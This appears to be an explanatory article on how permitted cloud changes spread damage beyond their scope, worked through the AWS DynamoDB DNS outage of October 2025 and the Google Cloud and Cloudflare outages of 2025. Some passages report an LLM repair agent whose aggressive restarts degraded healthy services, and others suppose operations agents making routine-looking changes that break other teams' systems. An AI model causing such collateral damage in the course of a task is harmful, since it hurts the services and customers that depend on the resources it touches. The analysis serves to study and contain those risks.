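# Agent actions whose effects spread beyond their permitted cloud resources

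## How cloud permissions are scoped and what they leave out

In cloud computing, customers rent computers, storage and networks from a provider that runs them in its own data centres. Customers and the provider's staff change these systems by sending requests over a network, and each request must pass a permission check. A permission states which operations an actor may carry out on which resources. A resource is a single object that a permission can name, such as a server, a database or a storage bucket. The actor may be a person, a script or an operations agent, which is an AI agent that uses tools to diagnose or change running cloud systems.

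Some permitted changes damage resources the actor had no permission to access, because other systems read the changed resource, need it to run, or draw on the same capacity. Several large cloud outages happened this way. People or ordinary automation caused most of them, so any lesson for AI agents is an inference.

### One rule and its check

Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its permission system Identity and Access Management (IAM). In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) list four main components of an IAM rule: the principal (who is asking), the actions, the resource, and the effect, which is either "allow" or "deny". A rule can also include conditions, according to AWS's *IAM JSON policy element reference*.

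This example uses the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as db.example.com into the numeric addresses computers use to find one another. Each translation is a record, and a zone holds the records for one domain. The rule below lets one role (a set of permissions an actor can take on) change a single record. The role and the record are invented, but the pattern comes from the sample rules in AWS's *Using IAM policy conditions for fine-grained access control*.

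| Part of the rule | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Who | the role "dns-editor" | whoever is acting in this role |
| Effect | Allow | a matching request may go ahead |
| Operation | ChangeResourceRecordSets | change records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service |
| Resource | the zone for example.com | no other domain |
| Condition | name db.example.com, type A, change UPSERT | only this address record, and only to create or overwrite it |

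Suppose the role sends a request to point db.example.com at a new address. AWS denies every request by default, except those from the account's root user (AWS, 2025). Its enforcement code first checks all the policies that apply to the request for a matching "deny". If it finds one, AWS refuses the request, whatever the other rules allow. If it finds none, it looks for an "allow", and the rule in the table matches this request on every line. An organisation can also set ceilings on what its accounts and roles may do, and each ceiling that applies has to allow the request as well. If the role had tried to delete the record or edit www.example.com, no "allow" would have matched and AWS would have denied the request by default.

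The decision to allow an action depends only on information about the actor and the request. AWS's conditions for changing DNS records cover the record's name, its type and the kind of change, but not the new address, so a mistyped address is allowed just as a correct one would be. The decision also doesn't depend on how many programs look up the record.

### Where a change goes after the check

Engineers divide a cloud service into a control plane, the systems that create, configure and place resources, and a data plane, the systems that do the everyday work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classes launching a server as a control-plane action and the running server as part of the data plane. Editing a DNS record goes through Route 53's control plane, while answering lookups is data-plane work. The control plane therefore checks permission for the edit, but the effects appear elsewhere,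 often in another team's systems.

Most programs look up a DNS record through an intermediate server called a resolver, which stores each answer for a period set in the record itself, known as the time to live. If the record changes while the resolver holds a copy, programs that use that resolver keep getting the old answer until the copy expires.

Providers also divide their hardware by location. AWS's *Regions and Zones* defines regions as separate geographic areas and availability zones as isolated locations within a region. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, each zone consists of one or more data centres with independent power and networking, and lies up to about 100 kilometres from the others in its region. Each zone is meant to be its own failure domain, a group of resources that one fault can take down together. AWS also staggers its software updates so that the zones of a region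 do not receive them at the same time. These measures help a good deal against floods and power cuts, but much less against a wrong value in a record that programs in every zone look up.

### Permission and authority

The computer security terms for this gap predate commercial clouds and come from work on object-capability systems. In these systems, a program can affect an object only by holding a reference to it, so the reference is itself the permission. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permission, meaning the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly, from its authority, meaning the effects it can cause directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

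Miller and Shapiro give the example of a password file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If the system lets Alice send messages to Bob, and she sends him copies of the file, Bob has authority to read it without having permission. An auditor who listed everyone with permission to read the file would miss Bob. The distinction also complicates the principle of least privilege, which says that an actor should hold only the rights its task requires. Miller and Shapiro note that it is unclear whether the principle refers to permissions or authority, and they call the difference enormous.

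The authority of a single cloud action is its reach, meaning every resource whose behaviour the action can change, directly or through other systems. Miller and Shapiro were mainly concerned with untrustworthy programs, whereas a DNS edit usually goes wrong by accident. The distinction between permission and authority still applies, because it concerns cause and effect, not motives.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is not enough for AI agents, because an agent's operational reach depends partly on what other agents do with its output. In the model, one agent is linked to another only if it can write to a resource the other can read, or if the two can communicate directly. Links count only if they are serious enough to meet a policy threshold. Parisel presents the result as a map of exposure and does not claim that any given path has led to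 harm.

### Scope, reach and three kinds of dependence

Let *a* be an action, and let W(a) be the set of resources that *a* writes, which here includes creating and deleting them. Let S be the actor's resource scope, the set of resources that its permissions allow it to change. Leaving aside the details of operations and conditions, the permission system tests whether

W(a) ⊆ S,

that is, whether everything the action writes lies inside the scope.

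To find the reach, begin with W(a). Add every resource that depends directly on something in that set. Then add whatever depends on those, and carry on link by link until a round adds nothing new. The process must stop, because the number of resources is finite. Call the result R(a). For the action's effects to stay within the actor's permissions, the condition would have to be

R(a) ⊆ S.

W(a) is always a subset of R(a), so the second condition guarantees the first, but not the reverse. A nonlocal side effect is an effect of a permitted action on a resource outside S. The resources where one can occur are those in R(a) but not in S.

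Very few useful actions on shared resources meet the second condition. For example, a DNS record exists for other systems to read, so a record whose whole reach lay within its editor's scope would hardly need to be in DNS. The practical questions are how much of an action's reach lies outside S and which links spread harm. Three kinds of link count as dependence.

An action can affect other services when they read what it wrote. A service looks up a record, loads a settings file or copies a table of rules, and then acts on the contents. Parisel's links through shared resources work this way.

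*Others need the resource in order to run.* The damage comes from the resource being absent, stopped or slow, even though its contents may be correct. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a test application of 30 Kubernetes pods (small groups of programs that run together) and let a large language model carry out repairs directly. When the fault was a memory leak, the model's aggressive restarts cascaded through three downstream services, and 35% of the previously healthy services got worse after the repair.

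*Others share capacity with the resource.* Two services may exchange no data and still run on the same machines or send traffic through the same network link. If a change makes one use much more of that shared capacity, the other slows down or fails.

Links between services that only compete for the same processors are rarely written down. Engineers can use configuration files and traffic logs to map which service calls which, but these services don't call each other, so the map omits the link. The formal models have a similar gap. Miller and Shapiro exclude covert and side channels, which are influences that pass outside the pathways their model describes, and contention for a shared machine is closely related to these.

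### One record and forty services

In a hypothetical company with 40 services, 38 look up db.example.com to find the customer database. The role from the table may edit only the DNS record for that name, so S has one member. An actor in the role overwrites the address in the record and gets one digit wrong.

W(a) contains only the record, which lies inside S, so the check passes as designed. The first round of links adds the 38 services that read the record, all of them outside S. Even a role with the narrowest scope the company could give it can therefore cause nonlocal side effects in any of those 38 services.

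The other two services never look up the record. One mails invoices and calls the billing service, which is among the 38, so the second round adds it and the count rises to 39. The other resizes images. It doesn't interact with the database or any service that uses it, but it runs on the same machines as several of the 38. When those services retry their failed connections many times a second, they take the processor time it needs. R(a) would include all 40 services only if the company's service map showed the shared machines. Otherwise, the calculation gives 39, and the map doesn't show why the image service fails.

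R(a) is an upper bound on the damage, and often a loose one. Suppose 12 of the 38 services look up the address only when they start, then keep their database connections open. The wrong address doesn't affect them until they restart. The other 26 pick it up as their cached copies expire, within about a minute if the time to live is 60 seconds. Miller and Shapiro distinguish two ways of bounding authority. The first uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every program might do anything its access allows. The second gives a tighter bound by also considering how some of the programs actually behave. R(a) is a bound of the first kind, and accounting for the 12 services' open connections moves the estimate towards the second.

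Engineers deliberately build some systems to behave like those 12. AWS's *Static stability* describes services that keep their existing state and continue working when a dependency fails. For instance, a running server doesn't need the control plane to stay up, or even to reboot.

How much a last good copy helps depends on how the source fails. *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* (Lawrence, Kumari and Sood, 2020) sets out an internet standard that lets a resolver keep using an expired record when it cannot reach the servers that hold the original, with a suggested limit of one to three days. But any valid reply from those servers replaces the old copy, even if the reply is that the name does not exist. Lawrence and colleagues concede that such a reply about a name that used to exist might well be an error, but they keep the behaviour because a resolver has no effective way to tell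 an operator's mistake from an operator's intention. The stored copy therefore protects the 26 services if the DNS servers stop responding, but not if an actor with permission to edit the record mistakenly deletes it or enters a wrong address.

Cai and colleagues quantify R(a) with a system called GuardedAct. It finds every service within three links of the one a proposed repair targets on a dependency map, weights each by its share of traffic and by how much of a simulated minute it would spend degraded, and adds up the results. They stopped at three links because they found in a pilot study that less than 2% of the degradation occurred further out. Across 500 trials, direct execution by the language model degraded 25.6% of the previously healthy services, compared with 5.2% for GuardedAct, although GuardedAct also passed 35% of the actions to a human for review.

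These figures are encouraging, but they come from one benchmark application with five types of fault, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate assumes a complete dependency map. The simulation copies the same map, so it would miss any dependency the map omits. In the forty-service company, it would predict the effect on the invoice mailer but miss the effect on the image service. R(a) is an upper bound only if the map includes every link. If the map is incomplete, the calculated value can be too high or too low.

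### Over-broad scope is a different fault

Much of the writing on cloud permissions deals with actors that hold permissions they don't need. Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured this in 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand. They worked out from the source code which permissions each application needed and compared these with the permissions it had. On average, an application held 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Only 47.7% of the applications had any excess permissions, and the worst excesses came from wildcards, which grant whole families of operations with one symbol.

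One of their cases is a task-management application made up of five functions. Each function had six permissions on the application's database table but needed only one. The function that lists tasks could therefore also delete them. If an attacker had taken over that function and wiped the records, the effect would still have been local, because the rule allowed the deletion, the damage fell on a resource inside the scope, and a narrower rule would have prevented it. Limiting each function to the one permission it uses removes 83.3% of the permissions and leaves the application working.

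That remedy doesn't help the forty-service company, where the role can already edit only one record. Widening the role instead would replace one fault with the other. If the role could also change all 40 services, R(a) would lie wholly inside S. The wrong address would then have no nonlocal side effects, but it would still break the same services, and the role would be badly over-privileged. Meeting the containment condition keeps an actor's effects within its rights but doesn't limit how large those effects are.

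Security writers often use "blast radius" for the extent of possible damage, which can blur the difference between the resources an agent may access and the effects of its actions. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), blast radius depends on what an agent can effectively do, which leaves room for indirect effects. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition for AI agents that delegate work to one another: an agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources in its scope whose individual risk scores fit within its remaining risk budget. From this definition, the paper derives a containment guarantee that the damage from a compromised sub-agent cannot exceed what its scope and budget permit.

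The proof shows that each sub-agent's set lies inside its parent's. In the forty-service company, though, that set could contain at most the DNS record, not the 38 services that read it. The risk scores could partly make up for this. The infrastructure assigns each resource a score between 0 and 1 at deployment, and someone who knew about the 38 services could give the record a score high enough to put it beyond the agent's budget. The guarantee would then depend on how complete that person's list of dependent services was.

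## DNS records: the AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the DNS record for dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com became empty. Customers and other AWS services use that name to reach DynamoDB, AWS's managed database service, in us-east-1, AWS's largest region, in Northern Virginia. The disruption lasted until 2:20 PM the next day. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, received more than 17 million reports about the services of 3,500 organisations, according to Ars Technica's *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* (2025).

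AWS published its account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, three days later. According to it, the trigger was a latent defect in the software that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records. A latent defect is a fault that does no harm until a later event sets it off. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained much more of the mechanism in a conference talk that December (transcript from Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*).

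### How DynamoDB's records stay current

DynamoDB keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region because it spreads its traffic over hundreds of load balancers, which accept connections and pass them on to servers. The records have to change whenever the service adds capacity or hardware fails, so software updates them in two stages. First, the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan that lists which load balancers should serve each endpoint (a name that customers connect to) and how much traffic each load balancer should get. DNS Enactors then apply the plan through Route 53. AWS runs one Enactor in each of three availability zones, and they work independently so that if one zone fails, the other two Enactors can carry on.

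As Howard described it, an Enactor builds a complete new tree of records for each plan, with the load balancers' addresses at the bottom, rather than editing the live addresses in place. It then changes the alias record at the top, which customers look up, to point at the new tree. It can undo a change by pointing the alias back at an older tree. Every plan leaves a tree behind, so after installing a plan, an Enactor also deletes any plans that are much older.

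An Enactor must take a lock before changing an endpoint, to keep two Enactors from changing it at once. If the lock is already taken, the Enactor waits and tries again. Each endpoint has its own lock, stored as a text record in Route 53. Other AWS teams that use this pattern store the lock in DynamoDB, but DynamoDB's own recovery software can't depend on DynamoDB.

### The race

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It makes this check only once, even if it then spends a long time waiting for locks. On 19 October one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind the others. AWS described this in its summary as "unusually high delays", and Howard later conceded that the wording was too vague.

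The table follows that Enactor and one of the others. The plan numbers come from Howard's illustration and are made up.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Alias points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the last plan applied, and starts work | Works on the same plan | an earlier plan |
| 2 | Fails to get a lock, waits, tries again | Installs newer plans, up to 145 | plan 145 |
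| 3 | Gets the lock and installs plan 110 without checking again | Starts deleting plans much older than 145 | plan 110 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 110 | nothing |

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that occurs only when concurrent steps happen in an unlucky order. Each Enactor followed its rules. Plan 110 was far older than plan 145, and the clean-up step is meant to delete such plans.

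Two outside engineers reconstructed the race from AWS's published account. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used a program that tries every ordering of steps and reports any that break a stated rule. With one Planner and two Enactors, it found a failure involving only four plans. The faster Enactor installs plan 4, the slower one then installs plan 3, and the faster one deletes plan 3. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, started with a version in which an Enactor did all its work in one indivisible step, and the race couldn't occur. When he split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the race appeared and broke the rule that the active plan must never be deleted.

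AWS's engineers had no such model of this system before the outage. They built one afterwards and found that the original design was correct and that later code changes had introduced the race, so a full check of the original design would have missed it.

The Planner was still producing plans, and the next one should have replaced the empty record, but every Enactor failed whenever it tried to install a new plan. Each installation also updates a rollback record to point to the previously active plan, and Route 53 makes both changes or neither. That plan no longer existed, and the code couldn't handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing.

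Lorin Hochstein's *AWS reinvent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) lists five mechanisms that AWS had added to make the system more reliable, but that combined to cause the failure: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transactions and the rollback record.

### Repairing the record

Engineers took two hours and 37 minutes to restore the record, partly because of a coincidence. One availability zone began losing network traffic seconds before the first DynamoDB alerts, and an automated triage tool identified the network as the likely cause. *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely Orosz, 2025), which draws on an interview with Gavin McCullagh, an AWS engineer who took part in the response, reports that responders concentrated on the network until about 12:26 AM. Five minutes later, they looked up DynamoDB's address and found a problem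 with its DNS records. The DynamoDB team had an alarm that identified the cause, but hundreds of others were going off, and Howard said it took 15 minutes to find.

Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, didn't find the cause immediately either. After the outage, the team asked it to search the logs for the sequence of events. The first failure it flagged had occurred more than a minute after the outage began and was an effect of the missing record. Howard still found the assistant very useful because it narrowed the engineers' search. An operations agent with permission to make repairs might have acted on that finding.

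At 1:15 AM the responders forced the correct addresses into the DNS resolvers of AWS's internal network. That restored IAM and several other services in the region before outside customers could reach DynamoDB. Fixing the public record took longer because many of the responders' repair tools relied on the Enactors, and they had never had to overwrite these records by hand. They stopped the automation, deleted the broken alias and created a new one that pointed at a surviving backup tree. All the DNS information was correct by 2:25 AM, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as resolvers discarded the empty answer they had stored.

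The internet standard that lets resolvers keep using expired records would not have helped, because the DNS servers were working and returned a valid reply with no addresses.

### Why the outage continued for twelve hours

Most of the outage came after the DNS record was corrected. The systems that depended on DynamoDB had changed state while it was unreachable, and the correction didn't reverse those changes.

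EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, called instances, which run on AWS's physical servers. A subsystem called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical server and must check the server's state every few minutes to maintain the lease. Those checks depend on DynamoDB. They failed from 11:48 PM, and the leases gradually expired. EC2 doesn't place new instances on a server without a lease, so customers who tried to launch instances got errors about insufficient capacity even though the hardware was there.

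When DynamoDB came back, the manager began renewing leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out, and the manager queued more. AWS describes the result as congestive collapse, in which the manager kept working but made no progress. The engineers had no written procedure for this. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the manager's machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 AM every physical server had a lease again.

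New instances could now start, but many couldn't communicate. Network Manager, which sends each new instance its network configuration, had a large backlog from the night. By 6:21 AM its updates were running late, and this affected the Network Load Balancer, which regularly tests the machines behind it and takes failing ones out of use. The tests reached new instances before their network configuration did, so healthy machines failed one test and passed the next. The repeated changes overloaded the testing system and delayed its checks, which triggered automatic failovers that took working capacity out of DNS.

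Engineers turned off the automatic failovers at 9:36 AM, which ended the extra connection errors. Network configuration was back to normal speed by 10:36 AM, and EC2 had fully recovered by 1:50 PM. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM.

Instances that were already running at 11:48 PM stayed healthy throughout, consistent with AWS's design principle of static stability. Programs on them could still fail if they needed DynamoDB. Customers can apply the same principle by paying to run spare servers in advance. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* gives the example of a workload that needs six servers across three zones. To survive the loss of one zone without launching new servers, it has to run nine, which is 50% more.

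Services that routinely replace their servers did worse. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, replaces a cluster's servers when their credentials expire without being renewed. Those replacements stalled because EC2 launches were failing, which left the clusters unavailable. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair. Lambda also lost capacity because failed health checks shut down some of its instances while launches were still impaired. An operations agent that tried to fix slow servers that morning by replacing them could have made things worse in the same way, even if it had permission to change only its own servers.

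### Effects outside the region

Some of the damage reached every AWS region. According to AWS's IAM documentation, all commercial regions share one IAM control plane, located in Northern Virginia. Each region can check requests against its own read-only copy of the permission data, but a defect made Redshift call IAM in Northern Virginia directly to look up which groups a user belonged to. As a result, Redshift customers in all regions could not run queries with IAM user credentials until 1:20 AM. Some customers outside Northern Virginia, including those using root credentials, also got errors when signing in to AWS's web console.

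Customers couldn't open or update support cases either. AWS's Support Center had moved to another region, as designed, and was built to bypass the subsystem that supplies account data if a request to it failed. But the subsystem began returning invalid data instead of failing, so the Support Center didn't bypass it and blocked legitimate users until 2:40 AM.

The outage also affected companies that didn't host their products on AWS. incident.io, which helps other companies manage outages, runs on Google Cloud. In *Service disruption on October 20, 2025*, it reports that the outage affected several of its services, including on-call notifications, because some of its suppliers depended on AWS. It's hard to see how AWS could have included such an indirect link in a dependency map.

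### What narrower permissions would have changed

AWS's summary doesn't discuss the Enactors' permissions, but the Enactors were built to maintain these records, and Route 53 accepted their changes. According to Howard, Route 53 worked normally throughout. Everything the Enactors wrote was therefore within their resource scope (W(a) ⊆ S in the earlier notation). The damage spread because so many other systems looked up the record.

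Narrower permissions would probably not have prevented the outage. If AWS had given the clean-up step its own role, with permission to delete old plans but not to change the alias, that role could still have deleted plan 110 and left the alias pointing at nothing. A rule against deleting the active plan would have prevented this, but enforcing it requires checking where the alias points at the moment of deletion, which a permission check that considers only the actor and the request can't do.

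The deletion that caused the outage also looked routine. The Enactors were about three years old and regularly installed plans and deleted old ones. A reviewer who approved or rejected changes by type would have had no reason to stop this one.

Permission to edit any directory that programs use to find one another carries the same risk as permission to edit DNS records. APNIC's *Is it really always the DNS?* (2025) quotes a test from the engineer Paul Tagliamonte, in which DNS wasn't the cause if an explanation still makes sense after replacing "DNS" with any store that maps names to addresses. By that test, DNS didn't cause the October outage, since an empty entry in any other directory would also have cut DynamoDB off.

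No AI agent was involved in the race condition, but agents could cause one like it. Demirbas describes the flaw as a gap between checking a condition and acting on it. An operations agent leaves a similar gap when it reads the state of a system, plans for several minutes and then makes a change. If several agents maintain the same records in parallel, each can act on information that another has already made out of date.

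An agent might also plan to edit DNS records as an emergency repair, for instance to send users to a healthy region. AWS re:Post's guide advises against relying on this, because the control plane for Route 53's public records is in us-east-1. It recommends health checks, set up in advance, that redirect traffic without any edits. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Route 53 announces accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* introduced an option that aims to restore customers' ability to change public records within 60 minutes if services in the region fail. Even with this option, an agent could be unable to make the change for an hour.

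### Amazon's remedies

The same race could have happened in any region, so AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide, finishing at 5:38 AM on 20 October. DynamoDB could run safely with its DNS records frozen because the service adds capacity well before needing it. The team had tested a fix by 22 October and deployed it to every region by 28 October. AWS also promised further protections against applying incorrect plans.

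Its other remedies deal with how the damage spread:

- The Network Load Balancer gets a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.
- EC2's systems for distributing network configuration will limit incoming work according to the length of the waiting queue.
- New tests will exercise the recovery process that collapsed when the leases had to be renewed.

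Neither these changes nor the longer-term plan Howard described narrows anyone's permissions. To address what he called "a single update causing regional impact", AWS is dividing DynamoDB into cells, isolated copies that each serve some of the customers. Each cell will have its own DNS name and DNS management system. An Enactor could still empty a record, but far fewer systems would depend on it. The change is slow because customers have to update their software to use the new names.

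Howard also discussed sending routine DNS changes through a slower path. Most of the new plans came from changes that could have waited, such as added capacity. He said the race would never have surfaced if the system had generated fewer plans. However, engineers would then rarely use the fast path and might find it broken in an emergency.

In Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025), Hochstein warns that automation added for reliability also adds complexity and creates new kinds of failure, which are rarer but can be more severe. He counts the velocity control as an example, though he doesn't call it a mistake. He wants companies to invest in manual controls too, and in staff who know when to use them. The recovery supports his view, since engineers made progress at several stages by stopping or slowing automation. They halted the Enactors before replacing the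 alias, limited EC2's incoming work at 4:14 AM and turned off the load balancers' failovers at 9:36 AM.

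## Policy data copied to every region: the Google Cloud outage of June 2025

The DynamoDB failure was mostly confined to the AWS region where it began. Four months earlier, on 12 June 2025, one change to Google Cloud's policy data caused failures in every region within minutes. In its preliminary account, Google (2025) reported that the incident lasted three hours, from 10:49 AM to 1:49 PM Pacific time, and affected more than 70 cloud products and ten Google Workspace products, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Meet.

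### What Service Control does

Programs use Google Cloud by sending requests to its application programming interfaces (APIs), the operations each service offers to other software. A system called Service Control checks whether each request may go ahead. According to Google Cloud's *Admission Control*, a single call to Service Control can establish who sent the request, whether they have permission, and whether the customer's account has a billing or abuse problem.

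Service Control also enforces quotas, which limit how much of a service each customer may use. Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* describes limits on how many requests a project (a customer's container for cloud resources) may make per minute. The limit can depend on three settings. Suppose the default is 1,000 requests a minute and the service's operator raises it to 5,000 for one project. If the customer then sets its own limit of 2,000, the lower of the operator's and customer's limits applies, so the project may make 2,000 requests a minute.

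Service Control runs separately in each region and reads these settings from a database there. According to Google's full incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the database copies policy data worldwide almost instantly because quota management is global. A project can use several regions, and a region with an out-of-date limit would reject requests that the others accepted.

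### From the code release to the crash

On 29 May 2025, Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The code couldn't handle a missing value, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change was present. There was no such change during the rollout, so every region passed.

At about 10:45 AM on 12 June, a policy change went into the database with some fields unintentionally blank. In its preliminary account, Google called the change an "invalid automated quota update", so ordinary software probably made it. Within seconds, the database copied the change to every region. Service Control read it, ran the new code and tried to use a value that didn't exist, which is called a null pointer error. The program crashed, restarted and crashed again.

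Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had the new code's built-in off switch ready after about 25 minutes and finished rolling it out within 40. Regions then began to recover, starting with the smaller ones.

Recovery took much longer in us-central1, a large region in Iowa. As Service Control's many copies restarted there, they all read from the policy database at once and overloaded it. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random and increasing time before each retry, but Service Control had no suitable version of that safeguard. Engineers slowed the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in the region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

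Service Control crashed because it depended on policy data that was bad, and us-central1 stayed down because the restarting copies all depended on one database with limited capacity. The lease renewals that overwhelmed EC2 in October followed the same pattern as the restarts.

### Damage to other services

Google reported that existing infrastructure resources, such as servers already running, were unaffected. Some products took much longer to recover than Service Control. According to a copy of Google's status updates in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), the last to recover, at 6:18 PM, was Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs customers' machine-learning models.

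GitLab, which hosts software projects, ran its service across three zones. Its *Incident Review* (2025) records that all three were equally affected, so engineers couldn't move traffic to a healthy one. They couldn't open a support case in the usual way either, because Google's web console was down. The outage had also taken down Google's status page, so Google didn't post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

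Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, had an outage of two hours and 28 minutes. In the company's account, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, Hartman and Desai (2025) traced the failure to Workers KV, a data store that many Cloudflare products use for settings and logins. About 90% of requests to it failed because part of its central storage ran on another company's cloud. They didn't name the company, but ThousandEyes, a network monitoring firm, identified it as Google.

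Google already advised services in its documentation to accept all requests when a quota check fails, an approach called failing open, and it regularly injects a few errors to keep services from depending on the check. That advice was of limited use in June because the defect crashed the whole Service Control program, which also handles authorisation. Failing open is safe when a few requests go uncounted, but not when a service can't tell whether the sender has permission. Cloudflare's login product, Access, refuses people whose identity it can't confirm, so it rejected every identity-based login during the outage. Google has since promised to separate Service Control's functions so that one failed check doesn't stop the rest.

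Accounts differ on what the bad data was. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) recorded a steady run of "unauthorised" errors from Spotify and attributed them to corrupted access policies. Google described only quota policies with blank fields. Google's explanation seems sufficient, since services that got no response from Service Control could not have confirmed permissions either.

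### Why staging the code did not stage the risk

The crash required both the new code and the new data. Let *c* be the share of regions running the code and *d* the share holding the data. The share of regions that can crash is at most the smaller of the two:

crashing share ≤ min(*c*, *d*).

During the rollout, *c* rose gradually to 1 while *d* stayed at 0. No region could crash, so engineers learned nothing about the faulty part of the code from the healthy results. On 12 June, *c* was already 1, and *d* went from 0 to 1 within seconds. If the same data had arrived when only two regions had the new code, at most two would have crashed.

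Google concluded that a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects or regions at a time, would have exposed the defect in staging. But the new checks might have run there without crashing if the staging data had contained no blank fields. Even then, a flag would have reduced the damage if it had been on in only a few regions when the bad data arrived.

Feature flags can also cause the problem they are meant to prevent. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that keep software services running, includes ten faults in which a flag switches on a latent defect, such as a memory leak. Turning on a flag everywhere at once carries much the same risk as writing a new quota policy.

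As a broader remedy, Google promised to audit every system that uses globally copied data. It also promised to copy that data incrementally, leaving time to detect problems, even where the business wants instant consistency.

The action class here is worldwide configuration propagation, in which an actor changes one setting or data entry and software automatically copies it to machines in many failure domains without pausing for checks. In the notation used earlier, W(a) is a single policy change, and R(a) includes Service Control in every region and every service whose requests it checks. Google hasn't described the permissions of the software that wrote the policy, but permission to change only quota policies would have been enough to cause the outage.

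The same kind of fault caused a smaller incident on 27 February 2026, when a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all of Google's Gemini models activated code that failed on certain requests. Google Cloud reported that customers in several US regions and on the global endpoint got errors for one hour and 58 minutes.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's network failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Cloudflare's account on the day of the outage gave 28% as a share of web traffic rather than of applications.

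The outage began with a security fix. Researchers had disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a popular open-source framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall inspects requests for attacks before they reach customers' sites, and it had to examine more of each request to protect more React users. Engineers therefore began gradually releasing a change that raised the amount it could hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

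During the rollout, Cloudflare noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the larger size. Customer traffic didn't need the tool, so Cloudflare turned it off through a global configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was already reviewing that system because of an outage in November.

Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules, and the testing tool used it to run rules that weren't yet public. To turn off the tool, engineers applied a kill switch, which Cloudflare had built to disable misbehaving rules quickly. On the affected servers, each request then went through these steps:

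1. The software skipped the "execute" rule, as intended, and the test rules didn't run.
2. It collected the results of all the rules. For any rule with the action "execute", the code expected to find an object holding the results of the inner rules.
3. The skipped rule had no such object. The code tried to read from it anyway, failed, and returned an error page to the visitor.

The bug had been in the code for many years. Cloudflare's engineers followed the written procedure for the kill switch, which they had used in several earlier incidents but never on an "execute" rule. The bug affected only customers who used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules on the older version of its traffic-handling software. The newer version, written in the programming language Rust, handled the same change without an error.

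The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48, so even an attentive operator would have had about a minute to stop it. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers began to reverse the change at 09:11.

Cloudflare releases new software to its own employees first, then to growing shares of its customers, and can reverse a release automatically if something looks wrong. Configuration changes did not go through these stages. The company valued their speed because it lets the firewall respond quickly to new attacks, but it concluded after the outage that changes rarely need to deploy almost instantly. The change that turned off the testing tool, for example, could presumably have been deployed more slowly.

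An operations agent could easily have made the same choice, because disabling an internal tool that no customer uses looks like one of the safest actions.

### The objection that the defect was to blame

One could object that we learn little about configuration changes from either outage. Correct code would have rejected the blank fields or handled the skipped rule, so on this view the companies should fix their code without changing the permission to write settings. Both companies partly agree. Google promised better error handling, and Cloudflare called its bug a "straightforward error in the code".

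The two changes weren't equally innocent, though:

| | Google, June 2025 | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | in code added two weeks earlier | in code many years old |
| Trigger | a quota policy change | turning off a testing tool |
| Mistake in the change itself | yes, blank fields | none reported |
| Could a check of the contents have stopped it? | yes, by rejecting blank fields | probably not |

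A simple remedy was therefore possible in Google's case, since software could have rejected the policy before copying it. The objection fits Cloudflare's case better, where the setting was valid and the fault was entirely in the code that acted on it.

The engineers at Cloudflare didn't know about the bug before the change, and an AI agent in their place wouldn't have known either. Whoever sets permissions beforehand can't exclude settings that trigger unknown defects, so they have to assume that some permitted changes will trigger one.

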